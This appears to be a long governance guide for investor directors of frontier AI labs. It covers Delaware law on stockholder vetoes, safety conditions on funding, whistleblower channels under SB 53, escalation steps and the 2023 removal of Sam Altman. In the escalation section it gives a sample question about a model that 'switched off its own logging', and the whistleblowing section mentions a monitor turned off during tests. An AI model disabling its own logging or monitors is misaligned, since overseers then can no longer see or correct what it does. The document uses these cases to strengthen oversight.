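Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, and until recently it was unclear how much of that authority a board could give up by contract. The test case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank that made an agreement with its founder the day before its shares began trading. The agreement required the board to get the founder's advance approval for 18 categories of action and to give his nominees a proportionate share of the seats on any committee, according to Morris James' *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024). He could block new debt above $20 million, for example, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*.

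In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down five of the eight provisions a shareholder had challenged, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) recounts. The court objected more to where the parties had put the terms than to their content. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) notes that most or all of them would have been valid in the charter.

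The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, effective 1 August 2024. A company may now promise a current or prospective stockholder that it won't take a specified action, or won't take it until a named person or body consents. The text does not appear to require that person or body to be a stockholder, so it could be the safety committee or an outside reviewer. This is useful for safety terms because the investor can obtain a veto and give it to someone else.

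A court will not enforce a lab's promise to an investor if the promise contradicts the charter, or would be illegal if it were in the charter. But a promise does not contradict the charter just because the charter gives the board power over the same subject. A lab could therefore promise not to release a model before an independent review. Anthropic probably could not promise an investor a veto over the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, because its charter gives that choice to the Trust.

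The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026, but it did not decide whether the founder's vetoes had been lawful. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the shareholder had waited nine years to sue. The court treated the vetoes as voidable rather than void because the charter could validly have included them, so the delay defeated the claim.

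The Delaware Supreme Court followed the same reasoning on 7 May 2026 in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*. It also repeated a distinction between challenging a veto as written and challenging a particular use of it, where judges look at who did what, when and how. New vetoes now have a firm basis in the statute, but an investor who used a safety veto to extract a lower share price would give a challenger ample grounds to contest that use.

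BRP had responded to the lawsuit with a compromise that a lab could copy. BRP could act without the holders' consent if its independent directors unanimously decided, in good faith, that doing so was best for the company and its stockholders. A lab might accept a safety veto more readily with an exception like this, which could, for example, let it release an urgent security fix without waiting for consent. Because the decision has to be unanimous, one worried independent director could keep the veto in force.

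### What Open Philanthropy got for $30 million

The best-known attempt to buy influence over a lab's safety work was a philanthropic grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

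OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership instead. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the work the money would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI could matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

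The grant was for general support. Open Philanthropy's published account mentions no safety test that OpenAI had to pass before receiving the next $10 million, so the influence was meant to come from the board seat. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. These ties probably made it easier to talk frankly, but also made it harder for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI as an outsider would.

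Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". There is little public evidence on whether it did. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, an anonymous commenter who seems to have known the deal well writes that such influence is hard to establish. The commenter says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also recalls that Sam Altman's attitude to the grant was closer to "no worries if not" than to selling a board seat for badly needed cash.

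Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was gaining more from Open Philanthropy's approval than from its money, because the grant showed people who worried about AI that a funder they respected was backing the project. If so, Open Philanthropy could have asked for more in return for its endorsement. By early 2018 OpenAI was looking for a broader base of funders to pay for more staff and computing power, and $10 million a year would soon matter very little.

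The seat may still have had effects that nobody can measure. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### When investors' money pushed the other way

Investors have attached much larger conditions to OpenAI's funding, and these favoured a weaker nonprofit. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank announced the next big round, of up to $40 billion, in spring 2025. That round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

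Neither condition is known to have mentioned safety. But under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business, including the power to replace directors who neglected the mission. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The version the attorneys general accepted in October left the nonprofit in control and strengthened its safety committee.

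The investors got their restructuring, but the public got better oversight than the first plan offered only because two state officials intervened. The deadline may have helped the officials, since OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion if they held out until the new year. The episode also shows that staged funding can change a lab's structure when the amount is large enough and investors really want the condition met.

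In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares several labs and argues that the cost of building AI pushes them towards profit whatever their legal form. An investor who asks for a safety condition is working against that pressure, some of which comes from its own interest in returns.

### A $2 billion investment with half held back

Suppose an investor agrees to buy $2 billion of a lab's stock at a fixed price. The investor pays $1 billion at closing and owes the other $1 billion in six months if an independent reviewer accepts the lab's next risk report.

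If the investor made that decision itself, the share price would probably influence it more than the report would. Suppose the lab's value has risen by 50% after six months. The second $1 billion buys stock worth $1.5 billion, so the investor gains $500 million by accepting even a bad report. If the value has fallen by 40%, the same payment buys stock worth only $600 million, and the investor saves $400 million by finding fault with a good report.

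A reviewer with no stake in the lab doesn't face those incentives, but the contract has to define the reviewer's job. "Accept" could mean that the evidence adequately supports the report's conclusions. By that standard, METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's February report would have held up the payment until Anthropic supplied better evidence. The reviewer should see the unredacted report and receive a fixed fee in advance. If the reviewer rejects the report, the lab should have perhaps 60 days to fix the problem and resubmit the report.

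Venture lawyers already know how to write a clause that calls for an independent assessment. A drafting note in NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* suggests an independent appraisal when investors and the company can't agree on an asset's value. It advises them to agree beforehand on how to choose the appraiser, who pays, and whether the result is binding.

Even with a good reviewer, the investor and the lab can agree to waive the condition. Both have a reason to do so if the share price has risen, because the investor wants to buy and the lab wants the cash. The contract should therefore require the safety committee's written consent for any waiver.

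The lab may also be able to borrow the withheld $1 billion. At 9% interest, the normal rate on Broadcom's notes to Anthropic, six months of borrowing would cost $45 million. If fixing the safety problem would cost $200 million in delays, a lab that cared only about money would take the loan and leave the problem unfixed. The investor would have to withhold about $4.4 billion before the interest cost as much as the fix.

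Requiring the lab to announce a failed review could be more effective than withholding the money. If lenders responded by charging an extra 0.2 percentage points on $50 billion of planned debt, the failure would cost the lab $100 million a year. Or the contract could forbid the lab to release the model until the reviewer accepts the report, a restriction the lab couldn't avoid by borrowing.

### Will the lab find another funder?

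Investors have less leverage over Anthropic than over a lab that is short of cash. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, out of $141 billion raised. The $1 billion in the example would be less than 1% of that. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, according to Lévesque. Anthropic may need outside money again, because it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash. But by then it can also sell more shares to the public, who can't negotiate terms.

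The usual objection to safety conditions is that a lab will refuse them and take another investor's money. The careful investor then loses its board seat and its access to information, and the lab gets an owner who asks fewer questions. This is probably right when a single investor is dealing with a popular lab. The private sale of non-voting stock alongside Anthropic's flotation shows that the company had plenty of buyers.

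One reply is that terms spread, because investors in a new round often start from the previous round's documents and ask for at least the same rights. A promise won early can therefore last even if the investor who won it becomes a minor shareholder. The NVCA forms also include promises that have little to do with finance. JD Supra describes an earlier update that added a covenant to adopt an anti-harassment policy and a code of conduct. Such a policy, though, costs a company almost nothing, while a safety condition may cost a lab a month of sales. Bad terms can spread too, as OpenAI's restructuring condition did from one round to the next.

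Investors would have a better chance of getting a safety condition accepted if they asked for it together. Suppose a lab wants $30 billion and investors are offering $38 billion. If one investor with $2 billion insists on a condition, the lab can turn it down and still raise the full amount. If investors with $18 billion insist, the others can supply only $20 billion, leaving the lab $10 billion short. The lab could still refuse and either cut its plans or offer the others a lower share price, but refusing would be expensive.

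In 2003 ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a shared standard for environmental and social risk in large construction projects. Banks that sign it require independent review of the riskiest projects and write promises about these risks into their loan contracts. Several signatories still helped finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux fiercely opposed. A joint standard for AI investors could fail in the same way if each member decided for itself whether a lab had complied. Members would also need advice on competition law before agreeing on terms.

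No investor is publicly known to have withheld money from a frontier lab because of a safety review. The evidence that financial conditions change decisions comes from ordinary lending. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) found that companies cut their capital spending sharply after breaching a loan covenant, when lenders could threaten to demand early repayment. An investor with shares in a fast-growing lab has much less reason to enforce a condition that protects strangers than a lender has to enforce one that protects its own money, so the safety committee should also have the right to enforce safety conditions.

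## How can staff bring safety concerns to the board without retaliation?

Board papers, audits and conditions on funding all depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. At a frontier lab, that person is usually an engineer or researcher several levels below the board. Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but there is no public evidence that their warnings reached a director in time.

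A protected channel lets staff report concerns without exposure or retaliation. It is most useful to a director if no executive first decides which reports to pass on.

### Why warnings stop at a manager

Managers hear many worries that turn out to be unfounded, so they have to drop most of them. But the manager who hears a warning may also be responsible for the deadline it threatens. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, give other reasons why staff might not tell a supervisor. The supervisor may be part of the problem, or the employee may fear retaliation or blame for the consequences.

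Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company in June 2026. Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. These are Kim's allegations, and xAI did not immediately comment. If they are true, one manager was able to stop a safety warning from reaching company leaders by firing the engineer who was about to give it.

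Staff also have a lot of money at stake. Much of a researcher's pay is stock that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years. Suppose a researcher has $3 million of unvested stock and thinks there is a 10% chance she would be fired, and lose it, for reporting a problem. Reporting would cost her $300,000 on average, while most of the benefit would go to strangers.

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested stock. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. They said OpenAI's agreements could also penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that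 OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, tolerate open criticism, create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protect staff who went public after other routes had failed. California has since required the largest labs to have an anonymous internal process for reporting concerns.

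### What SB 53 gives staff

SB 53's staff provisions, in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw), protect a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists, a frontier developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report.

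Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process for covered employees to report what they believe in good faith to be a danger or breach of this kind. The lab must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. A director can fairly read that phrase to mean the reports themselves, with identifying details removed, and should not accept a count of them instead.

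If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the statute does not require the lab to share it with that person, though the other officers and directors must still receive it. The statute does not clearly forbid sharing the report with the accused, so the lab's own rules should.

An employee who sues has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make the lab pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

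The biggest gap in SB 53's whistleblower protections is who they cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* quotes the definition as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean much of the company or only part of the safety team. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming might not qualify. Other employees are protected if they report a breach of the law, but not a danger that breaks no law. Both protections generally exclude contractors, though labs often hire them to test models.

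Ba allegedly fired Kim before SB 53 took effect. At the time, California's general whistleblower law protected employees who reported legal violations, but not those who reported dangers that were legal. That may be why Kim's lawyers argue in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

The Institute for Law & AI also points out that an employee who uses the anonymous process in good faith may still lack protection under this section if a court later decides there was no reasonable cause. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. A damages claim by the employee is a bigger deterrent.

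An employee who writes privately to one director may also lack legal protection. A director has no power to run the company alone, so it is unclear whether a court would treat that director as a "person with authority over" the employee. The board can reduce this risk by formally naming the directors who may receive reports and by promising in employment contracts not to retaliate against anyone who reports to them.

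### Federal and European protection

American federal law has no equivalent aimed at AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help, but Congress had not enacted it by late January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI labs. A director should ask the lab's lawyers whether that has changed.

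Existing federal laws mostly concern investors. Under a Supreme Court ruling that AIWI describes, the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company and not to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud internally. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so this law could now help an employee there who tells the audit committee that the company is misleading shareholders about a serious risk. It would do little for an employee who thinks a risk is too high but agrees that the company has described it honestly.

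The EU's whistleblower directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects people who go to the press in a few situations, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. From August 2026, the AI Act is due to extend the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. But most frontier research happens outside the EU, so many of the people who would first see a dangerous model will have to rely on American law and the lab's own rules.

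### How a report should reach the board

Suppose an engineer discovers that a monitor was switched off during a week of tests that the risk report relies on. Her manager tells her to leave it until after the launch.

Any employee should be able to use the channel, whatever her job, and so should contractors, outside evaluators and former staff. The lab should accept any safety concern. If it accepted only those that met the law's definition of catastrophic risk, an employee who noticed a missing monitor would have to guess whether it could contribute to more than 50 deaths.

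She should be able to report from her own phone, without giving her name, and to answer questions through the same system. But anonymity may not protect her for long. If only five people knew about the monitor, her manager could easily work out who reported it. The investigator should therefore ask her to check the wording before anyone in her department sees it, and could request the logs for several tests at once to avoid pointing to her.

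The software should send an employee's report to the head of internal audit and the chair of the safety committee at the same time. If the employee accuses either of them, another independent director should receive it instead. Company lawyers can advise on the case but should not control it, since their client is the company. Management may comment on the report and supply evidence, but only the committee's staff should be able to close the case. Otherwise an executive could close it as "already being handled", and the directors would never learn of the dispute.

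An employee who reports a safety concern should get an acknowledgement within two working days and an initial answer within two weeks. The EU whistleblowing directive allows three months for feedback, which is nearly as long as the average gap between major models. If the report concerns a planned release, the committee should decide how to respond before the release. Someone could misuse this rule to delay a launch, but the committee can dismiss a weak report in an afternoon. If the report describes an event on the board's 24-hour list, every director should hear about it at once.

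For two years after an employee reports a safety concern, the lab should not dismiss her, cut her bonus or move her to a worse job without the approval of the committee or someone it appoints. If she disputes the reason for a dismissal, her stock should keep vesting until an independent person has reviewed the case. These rules can protect her only if someone knows who she is, so the reporting system should let her give her name to the investigator alone.

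Each quarter, the board should receive every safety report with names removed, along with how long each has been open and what the lab did about it. Directors should also learn what happened to the people who reported. If their bonuses fell by 25% while their colleagues' rose, someone at the lab needs to explain why, even if no single case looks like retaliation.

### What the labs' policies promise

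By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own policies on reporting AI safety concerns, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index scored nine companies' reporting arrangements against 29 criteria, using public documents and some companies' survey answers. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Individual scores may not be reliable. For example, OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it.

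| | SB 53 | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees | All staff and contractors | Staff and directors, and apparently some research partners |
| What they may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the safety framework; other policies cover other misconduct |
| Who receives it | The lab chooses | The Compliance team | The executive responsible for the framework, or the president if the report is about that executive |
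| Replies on safety concerns | Monthly updates | Notice when the review ends | No deadline that the index gave credit for |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The policy states that this process is not a formal investigation.

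The difference makes sense, because an employee who thinks a model is too risky may simply disagree with colleagues who have considered the same evidence. But under the policy, Compliance can decide that a concern has had proper attention and never pass it to the committee. The quarterly report that SB 53 requires should include some of these concerns. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention that report, the monthly updates, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this anyway, so a director there should ask to see the last two quarterly reports.

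Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the executive in charge of the safety framework, and reports about that executive go to the company's president. Both are co-founders, so an employee who thinks the founders have jointly made a dangerous decision would be reporting it to one of them. An Anthropic director could propose that the safety committee's chair also receive a copy of reports, which would take little effort. AIWI does credit Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to promise publicly to monitor and review its own whistleblowing system.

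The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies it scored zero for measuring whether their reporting channels work and zero for checking for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. Some labs may do this privately. If an investor director asks for these figures and management doesn't have them, the director has good reason to have internal audit collect them.

### Does internal reporting prevent harm?

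The best quantitative evidence on internal reporting comes from ordinary companies. Stubben and Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, including the one Anthropic uses. Firms that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less when they did face them.

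The two researchers' 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 firms. A firm that used its internal reporting system one standard deviation more actively than another had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average firm and one in the top sixth.

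Firms with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits. The researchers attribute this to most firms having problems, with the number of reports mainly reflecting how willing staff are to mention them. Managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it reaches a court. The researchers also found no evidence that firms with busier reporting systems had more staff going to regulators.

The study can't show that reporting systems caused the improvement. Well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and the researchers found that firms with weaker governance used their systems less. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a lab could avoid them for years while its models became more dangerous. Still, a director can cite the result when an executive presents a rise in reports as bad news.

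Reporting inside a company can still be risky for the individual. AIWI cites figures showing that 75% of people with successful SEC whistleblower cases had first reported internally, as had 95% of people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The second figure is high partly because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But it does show that a lab that invites staff to speak up internally is asking them to take a risk, and should protect them.

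### How to read a quarter with no reports

Management may present a quarter without safety reports as good news. Stubben and Welch wrote in an article for NAVEX Global (2018) that many executive teams had told compliance officers their "goal" was zero reports. A company can easily get zero reports if staff don't know about the reporting system or don't feel comfortable using it.

A rough calculation shows how much an empty quarter should worry a director. Suppose the director starts out 70% confident that the channel works. A working channel at this lab would receive three safety reports a quarter on average, and a broken one would receive 0.2. If reports arrive independently, the chance of an empty quarter is e⁻³, or about 5%, for a working channel and e⁻⁰·², or about 82%, for a broken one. Then:

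chance that the channel works = (0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.82) ≈ 12%

A quarter without reports has cut the director's confidence that the channel works from 70% to about 12%. The size of the drop depends heavily on how many reports a working channel would get. At a smaller lab that expected one report every six months, a quarter without any would lower the director's confidence only to about 63%.

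A quarter with no reports may also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary research and launch meetings, and staff at a healthy lab may settle most concerns there. The director should compare the channel's reports with other records from the same quarter. If the incident log shows that engineers argued over whether to stop a test, but nobody reported it, they may have resolved the argument or may not have trusted the channel. If staff use the channel to report harassment but never safety concerns, they know it exists.

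The committee can test the channel by having internal audit submit a realistic concern, without warning the people who handle reports, and timing how long it takes to reach a director. The lab should also survey staff anonymously on whether they know how to report and would feel safe doing so. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The director should ask for the safety and security teams' results separately, because a high company-wide average could hide the fact that a team of twenty is afraid to speak up.

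### When the complaint is about the company's strategy

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out.

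Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, and believed that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Coxon did not claim that the work was fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

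A reporting channel probably couldn't have resolved this, because Anthropic's leaders already knew about the race and had chosen to stay in it. But a director can compare what Hubinger wrote with the latest risk report. If the report describes the company's alignment work as on track and the person who leads that work disagrees, the directors have been misinformed.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 2024 letter mostly asked the labs for protection. This one may have turned to a government because many of the signatories thought no single lab could solve the problem. The number of signatures doesn't prove them right, but a director could ask how many of the lab's own staff signed and invite several of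 them to explain to the board what they would change.

### What a director can do in person

An investor director should ask to meet the heads of safety, security and evaluations at least once a quarter without executives present. These meetings should be routine, because a meeting called after a dispute will make it obvious who complained. The director should sometimes meet junior staff too, chosen at random from the relevant teams. The director can ask staff what they would delay if the decision were theirs, which sentence in the last risk report they would have written differently, and what they have stopped bringing up.

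The director should also offer an interview to everyone who leaves those teams. People who are leaving can often speak more freely, especially once the lab has settled their pay and stock. The director should ask whether anyone pressed them to sign an agreement that limits what they can say, and check the answer against the company's standard forms. Some will be angry or mistaken, so a single interview is weak evidence. But if three people leave the same team in six months and describe the same problem, the committee should investigate.

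Staff have good reason to be wary of an investor director, whose fund may gain from the release they want to delay. It would help if the director met them together with an independent member of the safety committee. The director shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because the director may have to act on a report of serious danger. But the director can honestly promise to keep an employee's name from management as far as the law allows, and to tell the employee before taking the matter further. The director should share what staff say with the committee and never with the fund.

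Executives may complain that these conversations undermine them. The complaint would be fair if the director gave staff instructions or took sides in a technical argument after hearing only one side. The director should tell the chair that the meetings are happening, pass urgent concerns to the committee, and leave the investigation to the committee's staff.

### Leaks and personal grievances

Some executives worry that a reporting channel will spread secrets. A report about a pathogen test could contain dangerous details, and one about a new training method could be valuable to a rival. The lab can deal with this by asking staff to describe the problem first and leave sensitive files where they are for an investigator with clearance to examine. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, while preserving the right to make legally protected disclosures.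 An employee with a trusted way to reach the board also has less reason to go to a journalist.

Company lawyers may worry more about the written record. Stubben and Welch note that management may see these reports as a paper trail that plaintiffs could subpoena. That is a risk for a lab that plans to ignore the warnings, but responding to them also creates evidence in the lab's defence.

More evidence supports the worry about personal grievances. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports concerned human-resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which American law had required the reporting systems. If a lab received 200 reports a year in similar proportions, about 110 would concern human resources. Two or three people could sort the reports and send those about safety to the committee,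 which might have only a handful to read each quarter.

Complaints need to be sorted carefully because retaliation can look like an ordinary workplace dispute. Suppose an evaluator refuses to approve a test, gets a poor performance review a month later, and complains that the review is unfair. Human resources would probably treat this as a grievance about a manager. Someone from the committee's staff should therefore read every personnel complaint from the safety, security and evaluation teams, and ask what the person had objected to before the dispute began.

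## What should the director do when warnings are ignored?

A warning can reach the board and still change nothing. Management may dispute it, promise to look into it after the launch, or answer a slightly different question. The director then has to press harder without losing the support of the colleagues whose votes could stop a release.

### Nine steps, from a question to a regulator

These steps run roughly from the least to the most disruptive.

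| Step | Take it when | How long to allow | Votes needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question with a deadline | Management hasn't answered the warning, or its answer conflicts with the evidence | Two working days | None | A vague reply that uses up time |
| Question and answer in the minutes | The reply is late, vague or disputed | The next meeting, or a letter to the chair the same day | None to ask, but a majority approves the minutes | Colleagues think the director is preparing for a lawsuit |
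| Session without executives | Outside directors need to talk freely | Two or three days | None | Executives hear of it and suspect a plot |
| Independent investigation with its own lawyers | The facts are in dispute, or someone may have misled the board | One or two weeks for a technical question, up to three months for misconduct | A majority of the board, or of a committee with that power | Leaks, and a launch that goes ahead in the meantime |
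| Motion to delay | A release condition fails, or the investigation will end after the launch | Before the launch, with a date for the next vote | A majority | A defeat that management treats as approval |
| Contractual veto | The contract lists the action | Before the company takes the step | None, because the investor decides | A lawsuit, or doubts about the fund's motives |
| Appeal to whoever elects the directors | A majority refuses to act on a serious danger | Days for a conversation, weeks or months for new directors | None | A breach of confidentiality |
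| Change of chief executive | The chief executive has misled the board or won't carry out its decisions | Long enough to prepare a successor | A majority | Staff and funders reverse it |
| Report to a regulator | The lab is probably breaking the law, or people are in imminent danger | At once if the danger is imminent, otherwise after internal steps fail | None | Legal action against the director, and the loss of colleagues' trust |

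A director who takes these steps one at a time could easily take three weeks to reach a motion to delay, and the model might be released by then. When a launch is close, it makes sense to start several steps at once and ask the board to hold the release during an investigation. If the danger is immediate, the director should go straight to whoever can stop the model.

The written question should be one that management can't answer with reassurance. For example:

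> The evaluator says the model switched off its own logging. Which version did they test, what has changed since, and who has checked that the change works? Please reply to all directors by 5 p.m. on Wednesday.

Copying in the other directors also matters legally, because nobody on the board can then claim not to have known about the warning. In oversight cases, Delaware courts are hardest on directors who knew of a serious warning and did nothing. Colleagues may take the message as a threat, so the director should telephone the chair first.

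A session without executives is harder to arrange if the chief executive is a director, because a board can't normally exclude a director from its meetings. The outside directors can still talk informally or meet as a committee. An informal conversation can't bind the company, but the director will learn from it which of the others are worried.

A contractual veto belongs to the investor, not the director, and few investors have one that covers safety. A director who thinks the investor should use its veto must also be allowed to tell it why, and that permission may be hard to get.

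Whether it helps to appeal to the people who elect the board depends on who they are. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove its four directors, according to Stokel-Walker. OpenAI's nonprofit can remove any director of the company. At Meta, the appeal would go to Mark Zuckerberg, who is also the chief executive, so it would achieve little.

If nothing else works, a director can have the minutes record a dissent, or resign. Recording a dissent has little downside and lets the director stay on the board. Resigning gives up the vote and access to information, and confidentiality may prevent the director from explaining the decision. Resignation has more force at a listed company. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, SEC rules require the company to disclose this within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about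 it.

### How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors replaced the chief executive after trying few other measures. They had the legal power to do it, but the decision was reversed in less than a week.

Some of OpenAI's directors had felt uninformed for years. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the board, learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports her testimony that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman also failed to tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time of the ChatGPT launch, testified that the board "voiced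 extreme concern" about it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit.

The dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman's honesty. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo a 52-page memo by disappearing email. Much of it was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever later testified that he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

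On 16 November those three and Sutskever, four of the board's six members, signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day in a short post saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman testified that he told the directors a blog post was a terrible way to do it and would cause chaos, and that they answered it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

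The directors lost the staff's support almost at once. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati wanted a fuller justification than the board had given her. Within two days the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

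Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then made it easy for staff to leave. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too.

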